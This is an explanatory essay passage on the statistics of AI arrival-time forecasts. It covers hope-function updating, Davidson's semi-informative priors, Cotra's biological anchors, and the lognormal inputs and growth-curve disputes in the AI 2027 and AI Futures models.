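The 1 − q in the denominator never shrinks, because a year without AI is certain if AI is impossible. Any hypothesis under which AI might have arrived that year loses a little credibility when it doesn't.

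A commenter in the LessWrong thread started with a 90% prior that AI is possible and N(2050, 10) for its arrival date if so, then calculated how the 90% would fall if AI had still not arrived by a given year. It would be 89.8% in 2030, 82% in 2050, 17% in 2070, and about 1% in 2080. With a wider normal, using a standard deviation of 17 years taken from a survey, it would be 52% in 2070. The probability also fell more slowly than under N(2050, 10) with two other distributions that had a mean date of 2050. In 2070 it was 69% with an exponential and 61% with a sequence of five breakthroughs, each with an exponential wait.

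The commenter was using an idea from Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. You are looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in your desk, and if it's there, it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. After you find four drawers empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it's in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both chances are 33%. So you can consistently become less confident that AI will ever arrive and more worried that it will arrive next year.

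Giving a small share to "never" stops the hazard under a normal prior from rising forever. Under N(2050, 10) with no such share, the hazard in 2070 is 24% a year. A 10% share cuts this to 4%. With that share, the hazard peaks at about 9% a year around 2059 and then falls, because from that point the forecaster's probability that AI will ever arrive shrinks faster than the normal's own hazard rises.

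It does so by making the forecaster conclude very quickly that AI will never arrive. Suppose that the forecaster with a median of 2032 had also given 10% to "never", and used the priors in the table for the remaining 90%. If transformative AI had not arrived by 2050, her probability that it ever would would be 2% with the normal, 15% with the lognormal and 62% with the Pareto. The normal's tail is so thin that it gives almost no probability to arrival after 2050. If she had started with no share for "never", the normal would instead make her almost certain that arrival was imminent.

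It also matters why AGI would never arrive. In a forecast by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023), two notes give a probability of 80% to 90% that AGI ever arrives, and attribute the rest to catastrophes that would prevent it. The formula above doesn't quite apply to that kind of "never", because a year with neither AGI nor collapse is certain if AGI is impossible, but not if civilisation may collapse first. Somebody who reaches 2050 with civilisation intact and no AGI has evidence against an early collapse as well as against early AGI, so the share for "never" should grow more slowly than the formula implies, or even shrink.

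### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving is the most thorough attempt to build an AI timeline from the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet. He defines AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched AI as a field. Since then, this person has received only annual figures for the inputs to AI research and the news that AGI didn't exist yet. Davidson asks what probability they could reasonably assign to AGI arriving by a given year.

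The simplest version applies Laplace's rule, with one trial a year and a flat distribution over p, the unknown chance that a trial succeeds. After n failures, the probability of success on the next trial is then 1/(n + 2), another hazard that falls with elapsed time. There were 64 failures by the end of 2020, which gives 1/66 for 2021. The chance of no AGI in the sixteen years to the end of 2036 is

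$$\frac{65}{66} \times \frac{66}{67} \times \dots \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 0.80$$

so the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by then.

Davidson rejected this number because of what the rule implies about 1956. With no failures yet, n is 0, and the chance of success in the first year is 1/2. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that, under this rule, the people at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within ten years with 91% probability. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises above 99%. The prior is meant to express ignorance, but it leaves out the common knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

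His solution was to replace the flat distribution over p with a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes the flat one. Two numbers fix it. One is the first-trial probability, 1/N, which expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone tried. The other is the number of "virtual successes", v, which expresses how firmly the forecaster holds that view. After n failures, the probability of success on the next trial is

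$$E(p) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. In Epoch AI's example, the probability of success starts at 1/100, and a hundred failures lower it to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. As v grows, the hazard becomes nearly constant and the wait nearly exponential. The number of trials until success follows a *beta-geometric* distribution, which has a long Pareto-like tail when v is small. Davidson mostly used v = 1, which puts the median at N − 1 trials.

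The result then depends almost entirely on N. Davidson compared AGI with several classes of achievement, including eleven ambitious technologies that took a median of 75 years, and famous mathematical conjectures, which had been resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He considered all these arguments fairly weak, but they led him to a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, with a central value of 1/300. With N = 300, the 64 failures only reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4%. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against building it soon. Anyone whose probability was much lower than about 5% must either have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or be relying on evidence outside the framework.

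The central figure rose to 8% when Davidson counted growth in researcher-years as trials and to 15% when he counted growth in computing power, because he expected both inputs to grow quickly. For his overall estimate, he initially gave 30% weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible, then updated these weights on the failure to develop AGI by 2020. This gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

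Assigning some probability to AGI being impossible had little effect here because the rest of the prior already gave early success a low probability. With N = 300 and yearly trials, an initial 10% on "impossible" grows only to 12% by 2020. Under Laplace's rule it would have grown to 88%, because that rule gives AGI a high probability of arriving almost immediately, so its continued absence would have been strong evidence for impossibility.

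One can fairly object that these hazards are highest in the first year, although AGI surely had a better chance in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. The yearly chance then starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly declines, much like a lognormal's hazard. The results for 2036 hardly changed, because Davidson assumed nothing about how many of the achievements were still missing in 2020.

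The 8% is now mainly of historical interest. Six more years without AGI have barely changed the framework's estimate. With yearly trials and N = 300, the chance for the next year falls from 1/364 to 1/370. Forecasters changed their minds because of evidence the framework excludes by design, namely how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving. Davidson listed this exclusion as a weakness. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The same kind of evidence now strongly suggests that they are too low. Kokotajlo, who estimates that AI already doubles the speed of software engineers at AI companies, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts, whereas the median of Davidson's central distribution comes after 2100.

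Davidson's models based on computing power came closer to predicting this than his others. The one with an upper bound, which had a rising hazard, gave a 29% chance of AGI by 2036, assuming developers would be spending $100 billion on computation by then. That was far above his overall estimate.

Forecasters now update much more on the pace of progress than on non-arrival. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. The author had thought unusually fast progress quite plausible and lowered the estimate because it had not occurred, whereas the absence of full automation in 2025 was no surprise. The post also gave a case for raising the probability of full automation by 2033, since the year's results had made a fast trend in the length of tasks AI can complete look more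 dependable. A forecaster can make updates like these only with a model that connects what AI can do this year to the arrival date, which a distribution over dates alone, normal or otherwise, does not provide.

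## Normal distributions on a logarithmic scale

The simplest AI timeline models are based on how much more computing power developers need and how fast they are getting it. The computation available for training is the budget multiplied by the computation a dollar buys, and better algorithms multiply the value of each operation. A forecaster may know such quantities only to within a factor of ten or a thousand, so it makes sense to use a normal distribution for their logarithms.

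### Multiplying many small effects

Suppose a quantity Y is the product of n positive factors. Its logarithm is then a sum:

$$\ln Y_n = \ln x_1 + \ln x_2 + \dots + \ln x_n$$

If these logarithms are independent and share a distribution with mean m and finite standard deviation s, the central limit theorem applies to them:

$$\frac{\ln Y_n - nm}{s\sqrt{n}} \;\to\; N(0, 1)$$

For large n, the logarithm of the product is therefore close to normal, and the product is close to lognormal, with a median of e^(nm). The standard example, from the university lecture *Lognormals and friends*, is random multiplicative growth, where a quantity is multiplied by a random factor in every period.

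Shared causes widen the spread of a product even more than that of a sum. If a cost is the product of ten independent factors, each with a standard deviation of a factor of two, the standard deviation of the cost is a factor of 2^√10, or about 9. If one shared mistake causes the errors in all ten, the standard deviation of the cost is a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

### From orders of magnitude to years

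*Effective compute* is the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Let X be the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which it still has to grow before transformative AI is possible, and let g be the number of orders of magnitude it grows each year. The wait is

$$T = \frac{X}{g}$$

If g is known and X is normal, T is also normal, because dividing by a constant only rescales the bell curve. If X is N(4, 2) and g = 0.5, the wait T is N(8, 4) years. Counting from the start of 2027, the median date is the start of 2035.

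This is probably the best argument for a plain normal over an arrival date. The required increase in compute is extremely skewed. Its median is a factor of 10,000, while its mean is a factor of about 400 million. But steady exponential growth takes the same time to cover each order of magnitude, so none of that skew reaches the date. (About 2% of the distribution has X below zero, which would mean that developers already have enough compute. A forecaster who rules this out has to truncate.)

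The argument depends on g being known and constant. If g could instead be 0.25, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, the wait is N(16, 8), N(8, 4) or N(4, 2), respectively. Slower growth makes the bell curve later and wider, so the mixture of the three has a long tail on the late side.

Or suppose the growth rate is known but falls. Dwarkesh Patel's argument about limits on chips, electricity and money implies a slowdown around 2030. In the last row of the table, g is 0.5 until the end of 2030 and 0.2 afterwards.

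| Growth in effective compute | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of waiting over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 0.5 a year | 2.9 years | 8.0 years | 13.1 years | 0.1% |
| Steady, but at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 2.3 years | 7.5 years | 18.2 years | 8% |
| 0.5 until the end of 2030, then 0.2 | 2.9 years | 14.0 years | 26.8 years | 27% |

All three rows use the same normal distribution for X. The slowdown doesn't change waits of up to four years, but it lengthens all longer ones because each further order of magnitude takes five years instead of two. The most likely single year is 2030, at about 5%, even though the median is the start of 2041. If growth kept halving every five years after 2030, effective compute would rise by only another 5.6 orders of magnitude, and 21% of the probability would fall on "never", even though the forecaster hadn't put in a probability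 for that.

This is the main mechanical reason why AI timelines skew late. Forecasters are unsure how quickly the inputs will grow, and many expect the growth to slow. The effect also appears in models that don't use a compute threshold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon of AI, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In this model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute doubles the wait for any given horizon.

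A normal distribution would be a poor choice for g because it allows zero or negative growth. If X and g are both lognormal, T is exactly lognormal, which is one reason later timeline simulations often use lognormal inputs.

### Biological Anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built the best-known model of this kind while at Open Philanthropy. Her threshold was an AI model whose impact, once many copies were running, would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and then when someone could afford it.

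For the first question she looked to biology. Four of her six "anchors" use a formula for the number of FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) needed for training:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the computation the model performs in one subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process what a human processes in a second. P is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The last term, KP^α, is the number of these horizons training must include, with α around 0.8.

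The multiplicative central limit theorem is a poor fit for this product, because the factors are neither independent nor similar in spread. For three of the anchors, Cotra took P to be proportional to F, so an error of one order of magnitude in F becomes an error of 1.8 orders of magnitude in the total. H, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty, could be anywhere from a second to 32 years, a range of nine orders of magnitude. She chose the distributions by judgement.

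| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Comparable to what one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
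| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Comparable to what all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

None of the six distributions is a plain normal on log compute. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied her estimate of the brain's computation by a lognormal skewed to the right on the log scale, with a median of three orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of about five. The evolution anchor's multiplier is similar but centred on zero orders of magnitude and skewed to the left, because researchers might find methods that need much less computation than natural selection. For H she used log-uniform distributions, which give every order of magnitude in a range the same probability.

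She then removed the part of each distribution that experience had ruled out. The largest training run she knew of, for the game-playing system AlphaStar, had used about 10^23 FLOP and hadn't produced transformative AI. She set the probability below that level to zero and reduced it by smaller and smaller amounts up to 10^27, because she thought some company would probably have paid for a run of that size if it would have worked. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The method is the same as cutting past dates off a timeline, but applied to compute instead of time.

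In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Cotra said that the combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She thought errors from outside the model were considerable but smaller than the uncertainty within it.

In a review presented in the forum post *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman objected to her averaging of the anchors' distributions because he thought it threw away information. If they are all measurements of the same quantity, he argued, one should multiply them point by point and rescale. For example, two normals on log compute, N(28, 5) and N(41, 5), can serve as rough stand-ins for the lifetime and evolution anchors. Averaging them gives a broad distribution with two humps, while multiplying and rescaling them gives N(34.5, 3.5), which is narrower than either and peaks at a value that is fairly unlikely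 under both. Roodman acknowledged that this looks weird, and offered it mainly as a reason to look for a single framework that reconciles the anchors.

The replies to the post defended Cotra, and they seem right to me about the method. Multiplication suits independent measurements of one thing, but her anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative model will be like. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors can't both be true, so it makes no sense to require them to agree.

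The second question, affordability, got much less attention. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025. Together these trends amount to growth of about 2.5-fold, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, a year. Each trend also had a ceiling; spending, for instance, could not exceed 1% of the largest country's GDP.

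The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 (which Cotra rounded to 2050) and about 78% by 2100. The 10th percentile is 21 years before the median, and the 90th is more than 48 years after it. This skew comes mostly from the ceilings on growth and from the 10% probability assigned to "none of these", which Cotra treated as no transformative AI this century. Little of it comes from the anchors, whose medians range from 6.5 orders of magnitude below that of the medium-horizon anchor to 6.5 above it.

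A lognormal fitted to these dates depends on its zero point, which is easy to get wrong. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, another forum post, gives a "bio anchors lognormal" with probabilities of 18% by 2036, 40% by 2060 and 80% by 2100. Those three numbers lie almost exactly on a normal distribution, N(2069, 36). Fitting a lognormal to the calendar year instead of the wait would give this result, because the logarithm is nearly a straight line between 2020 and 2100. The curve's median is 17 years later than Cotra's, and about 9% of its probability falls before she wrote the report.

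Readers disagreed about how much they had learned from the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* called the report the most useful on the subject, but doubted that a compute distribution more than 20 orders of magnitude wide should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard but valued the method for the limits it put on reasonable timelines.

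### Where the forecast went wrong

A median of 2050 now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) went back over the model and put most of the blame on growth. By its count, Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 above, probably because she expected a faster rise in spending before 2025.)

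The formula T = X/g shows how much the growth rate matters. In 2020 the medium-horizon anchor was 11.5 orders of magnitude away from the largest training runs. Steady growth of 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, would cover that distance in 21 years, by 2041. Growth of 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, would cover it in 11, by 2031. At the slower rate, the requirement would have to be almost 200,000 times smaller to bring the date forward by the same ten years. So a threefold error in yearly growth shifted the date as much as an error of that size in the requirement, which takes up most of the report.

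About three quarters of the shortfall, on a log scale, came from algorithms. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the later estimate is 3.0 times. Her main source was a study of the computation needed to match the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an image classifier. That amount had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had grown by a factor of 1.7 a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers could not optimise for it directly as they could for a benchmark. According to Astral Codex Ten, matching AlexNet was an easy task where researchers had already found the simplest improvements, and progress on harder tasks was faster. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this input.

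Growth doesn't fully determine the forecast, though. Astral Codex Ten relies on *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's model kept her method of estimating the compute requirement but added the speed-up from AI automating its own research. It originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Crox replaced its growth figure of 2.5-fold a year with about 12-fold, which moved the prediction only to late 2034.

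Crox also estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. (His average over several scenarios, with some slowdown in growth, was 2030.) The 2.5% is a judgement, and he admitted it was hard to ground in data. Still, the compute requirement in Davidson's model was at least as far off as the growth figures. Astral Codex Ten's account leaves this out and attributes the whole move to 2030 to the growth figures.

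The shape of the distribution had little to do with the error in the median. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out. The weighted average of the six medians on a log scale is 10^34.6, close to the medium-horizon anchor's 10^34.5, so a single normal centred near these values would have produced much the same median date.

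Astral Codex Ten also says that experience has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, since AI can already do most tasks that take humans seconds and is still not AGI. This conclusion seems premature, because Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model needs in training, and she thought that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer tasks. Also, growth of 10.7-fold a year from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 gives about 10^29 in 2026, which is nearly two orders of magnitude below that anchor's median.

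The choice of distribution did matter in the early tail. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research had criticised this in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, arguing that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency and the halving time of compute prices. With his own values, Hobbhahn got earlier dates, and by December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier.

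A distribution over growth rates would have brought Cotra's forecast only somewhat closer to today's. With steady growth of 0.56 orders of magnitude a year from 2020, a distribution of N(11.5, 4.2) for the distance reproduces her report's 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030. If she had given that growth rate half the weight, and a quarter each to the 1.03 that actually followed and an equally surprising slow rate of 0.30, the chance would have risen to 14%. She would have needed a better central estimate of growth to get most of the way to today's forecasts.

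## How timeline simulations choose their priors

Cotra used single values for growth rates, but later forecasters put a distribution on nearly every input. In this method, called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the arrival date those values imply, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting dates form the timeline. Forecasters choose a shape for each input's distribution and the equations that turn the inputs into a date, rather than choosing a shape for the date directly.

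### The AI 2027 forecast

The forecast that Lifland and Jurkovic published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 is probably the best-known example. It predicts when a *superhuman coder* will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the leading AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. One of its two methods adds up the seven gaps in ability mentioned earlier. The other extrapolates the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In March 2025, the best public model had a time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled human that long. The forecaster guesses how long this horizon must become before AI counts as a superhuman coder, and how long each doubling takes.

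Lifland and Jurkovic gave an 80% interval for each uncertain input, and their code fitted a lognormal to it. The median of the lognormal is the square root of the product of the two ends, and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(\text{upper end}/\text{lower end})}{2.56}$$

These were Lifland's main inputs:

| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon required | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
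| Doubling time of the horizon | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Lifland first estimated the required horizon at six months of real work, with an interval from one week to 12 years. He raised the estimate to ten years because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real projects, and because the people METR timed were not the best experts and didn't know the code they worked on. He had three trends to weigh for the doubling time. METR's horizon had doubled every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though the faster trend rested on few data points. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, was 2.5 months.

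He also had to decide how the doubling time would change. He gave 45% to exponential growth, where it stays constant, 45% to superexponential growth, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to subexponential growth, where each takes 10% more. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he recalls thinking that growth should probably be superexponential, but he gave the two main options similar weight because there was little empirical support and many people disagreed.

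The simulation then sped progress up as AI began to automate AI research. With this method, Lifland's median for the arrival of the superhuman coder was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. The most likely single year was 2026. The method that adds up gaps gave a median of December 2028. His actual forecast had a later median of 2030 because he expected the models to have missed something.

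### From a required horizon to a date

Lifland's interval for the required horizon spans a factor of 14,400, so the logarithm of the horizon has a standard deviation of ln(14,400)/2.56, or about 3.74. The mean of a lognormal is e^(σ²/2) times its median. Here that factor is about 1,070, so the mean required horizon is more than 10,000 years of human work.

As with a compute requirement, though, the mean doesn't affect the forecast, because the model uses only the number of doublings between 15 minutes and the required horizon. At 2,000 working hours a year, ten years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, and log₂(80,000) is 16.3. The standard deviation is log₂(14,400)/2.56, or 5.4. The prior on the number of doublings is therefore a normal distribution, N(16.3, 5.4). Lowering the top of the range from 1,200 years to 100 removes only 3.6 doublings from it, or about 16 months at the median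 pace.

The growth curve then converts the number of doublings into years. The table shows how long it takes to reach each of three possible required horizons, assuming an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and no speedup from AI research.

| Growth of the horizon | 1 month required | 10 years required | 1,200 years required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 2.4 years | 3.1 years | 3.4 years |
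| Exponential | 3.5 years | 6.1 years | 8.7 years |
| Subexponential | 5.4 years | 14.0 years | 30.5 years |

The same normal prior gives a date distribution with a short late tail under superexponential growth, a symmetric one under exponential growth and a long late tail under subexponential growth. Lifland wrote that he would ideally have liked an even fatter right tail than a lognormal for the requirement, but he expected growth to be superexponential by the time the horizons were years long. If he is right about the growth, a fatter tail would hardly change the dates. Raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 years adds about four months to the wait under the superexponential curve and more than 16 years under the subexponential one.

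### Checking the doubling time

The doubling time matters more because it multiplies the whole wait under every curve. It is also the input with the most data. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days (6.4 months) over the whole period of its data, with almost the same result on an old and a new set of tasks. For models released since 2023, the old set gave 165 days (5.4 months). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

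The lognormal fitted to an interval from 2.5 to 9 months has a median of 4.7 months (Lifland rounded it to 4.5), and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5. A doubling time of 3.6 months falls at its 29th percentile, and 6.4 months at its 73rd. The prior has held up well so far, but this was always likely because its range covers every trend METR had published by early 2025.

METR's new doubling time of 3.6 months is about halfway between the predictions of the two growth curves, so it doesn't settle which is right. Exponential growth would have kept the doubling time at 4.5 months, while Lifland's superexponential curve shortens it by a tenth of a month every month, to 2.5 months by November 2026. The underlying trend may also be slower than 3.6 months suggests, because the prior was meant to describe progress without help from AI, and AI had begun to speed up AI research noticeably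 by late 2026.

### The inverse Gaussian dispute

Peter Johnson, whose suggestions led Lifland to revise the model in May 2025, argued that the lognormal is the wrong prior for a doubling time and gives far too much probability to extremely fast progress. He proposed the *inverse Gaussian*, which describes how long a quantity takes to first reach a fixed level when it drifts upwards with random noise. The choice has some theoretical appeal because a doubling is a fixed distance on a logarithmic scale.

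Lifland compared the lognormal doubling-time prior with an inverse Gaussian that had the same mean and variance, and found that the two looked very similar. The inverse Gaussian assigns 10.2% probability to doubling times below 2.5 months, and the lognormal assigns 10%. The relative difference becomes large only much further into the tail, where the lognormal assigns 0.09% to doubling times under a month and the inverse Gaussian assigns 0.03%.

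Johnson then narrowed the objection to a second doubling time in the model, which applies after AI reaches the ceiling of RE-Bench. Its interval ran from half a month to 18 months. Even here, the matched inverse Gaussian has nearly the same 80% interval, from 0.44 to 18.7 months. The inverse Gaussian makes fast progress more likely over most of the range, with a median of 2.1 months against the lognormal's 3.0. The lognormal gives more probability only to doubling times shorter than about ten days.

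The distribution's shape was a minor problem, but Johnson had found a real problem with its width. The second doubling-time distribution has a higher mean than the first (8.0 months, up from 5.4), yet its 10th percentile is only a fifth as long. Johnson objected that the early dates then came from the forecasters' uncertainty, with no evidence that progress would be that fast. An inverse Gaussian with the same mean and less spread would have removed many of the early dates, but so would a narrower lognormal.

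### titotal's objection to the growth curve

The longest critique of the forecast left the lognormals alone. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist's blog post, declined to endorse them but concentrated on the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the time needed for n doublings is

$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

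As n grows, this approaches T₀/α. With a doubling time of 4.5 months and α at 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. titotal pointed out that the curve would predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 even if today's AI had a horizon of a nanosecond and a superhuman coder needed one of a trillion years. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with the starting horizon cut from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

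titotal also objected that α had no distribution at all. Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed it at 10% without giving a reason, although it was one of the inputs that mattered most. And many other curves grow faster than an exponential, so an argument for superexponential growth in general doesn't support this particular one. One of the arguments even pointed the wrong way. Lifland and Jurkovic had reasoned that companies now release models sooner after training them, which would tilt the trend further towards superexponential growth. titotal showed that a shrinking delay makes measured progress look faster than it really is.

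Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They dropped that argument, awarded titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, and agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. But they disputed that this invalidated the forecast, arguing that someone who was confident that growth was not inherently superexponential, but agreed with the rest of the model, would still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%. They also argued that every model of AGI timelines needs some inputs chosen by intuition, and that theirs was the least bad model available.

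I think titotal was right about the curve. An infinite horizon is defensible because AI may eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length, but the formula also fixes when that happens, and Lifland had little evidence for the timing. He now puts about 90% probability on superexponential growth, with a wide range of possible strengths. In the AXRP interview, he explains that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks should take fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks. To choose the strength, he wrote down how hard various jumps seemed to him before checking what dates they implied, and also gave some weight to how well the curve fitted past data. He still says the method's two biggest limitations are the shape of this curve and wild disagreement about the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

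### What moved the medians

Lifland revised the model before titotal's critique came out. The May 2025 version moved the horizon method's median 18 months later, to February 2029, and the gaps method's median 15 months later, to March 2030. The largest single change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to one median and 8 to the other. Lifland also put a distribution on α, which titotal later asked for, and this added one month to each median.

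Although α is an important input, uncertainty about it has little effect on the median date, because draws above and below 10% move the date in opposite directions and mostly cancel out. Centring α on a different value would have had a much larger effect.

In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug in how the model sped up research. If AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 at the superhuman coder stage, they had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, 0.1 and 7.5, on a log scale. The multiplier halfway there would then be

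$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

The code interpolated directly between 1.1 and 8.5, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. This changed the median date by about nine months.

### The AI Futures Model

That same month, AI Futures Project replaced the whole model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model changed the milestone to the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, and then followed progress through to superintelligence. It still sampled its inputs and extrapolated METR's horizon, but against the logarithm of effective compute instead of calendar time. The horizon therefore grows more slowly if investment or hiring slows, and faster if AI automates research. The model also treats *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, separately from coding.

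The median for full coding automation was three to five years later than in the *AI 2027* model. The group attributed most of the shift to its new treatment of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. It said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new data had.

Lifland then adjusted the output by hand. With his inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model left out. His experience supported adjusting by hand, since in April 2025 he had overruled a model median of December 2028 in favour of 2030, and he now thought 2030 looked better. The new adjustment moved the median by a year and a half and the 90th percentile by 23 years, which made the late tail much longer.

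The skew also affects how forecasters should expect their confidence to change. A member of the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should narrow the forecast on average, but not if AI turned out to be further away than they thought. The expected slowdown in compute and hiring stretches the late tail, so the forecast widens if the predicted date moves later. A normal prior on the date would not show this widening unless the forecaster changed its standard deviation as well as its mean.

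*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo cut his median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That threefold cut removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

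The group also compared the *AI 2027* scenario with actual events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised this estimate to about 75% in July.

By August 2026 the group wanted to rely less on the time horizon, so it added two other ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder has to be. One was coding uplift, the speed-up AI gives to software engineers. The other was the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and the overall forecast was the resulting mixture. All the forecasters gave uplift the most weight, because people disagree less about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than about what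 time horizon or revenue it would correspond to.

Kokotajlo noticed that his three methods gave nearly the same date and took this as some reason to be more confident. It is a weak reason, because he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster in the group, by contrast felt that the model's results were too confident. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and Halstead reduced these to 60% and 80%.

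### A model with eight parameters

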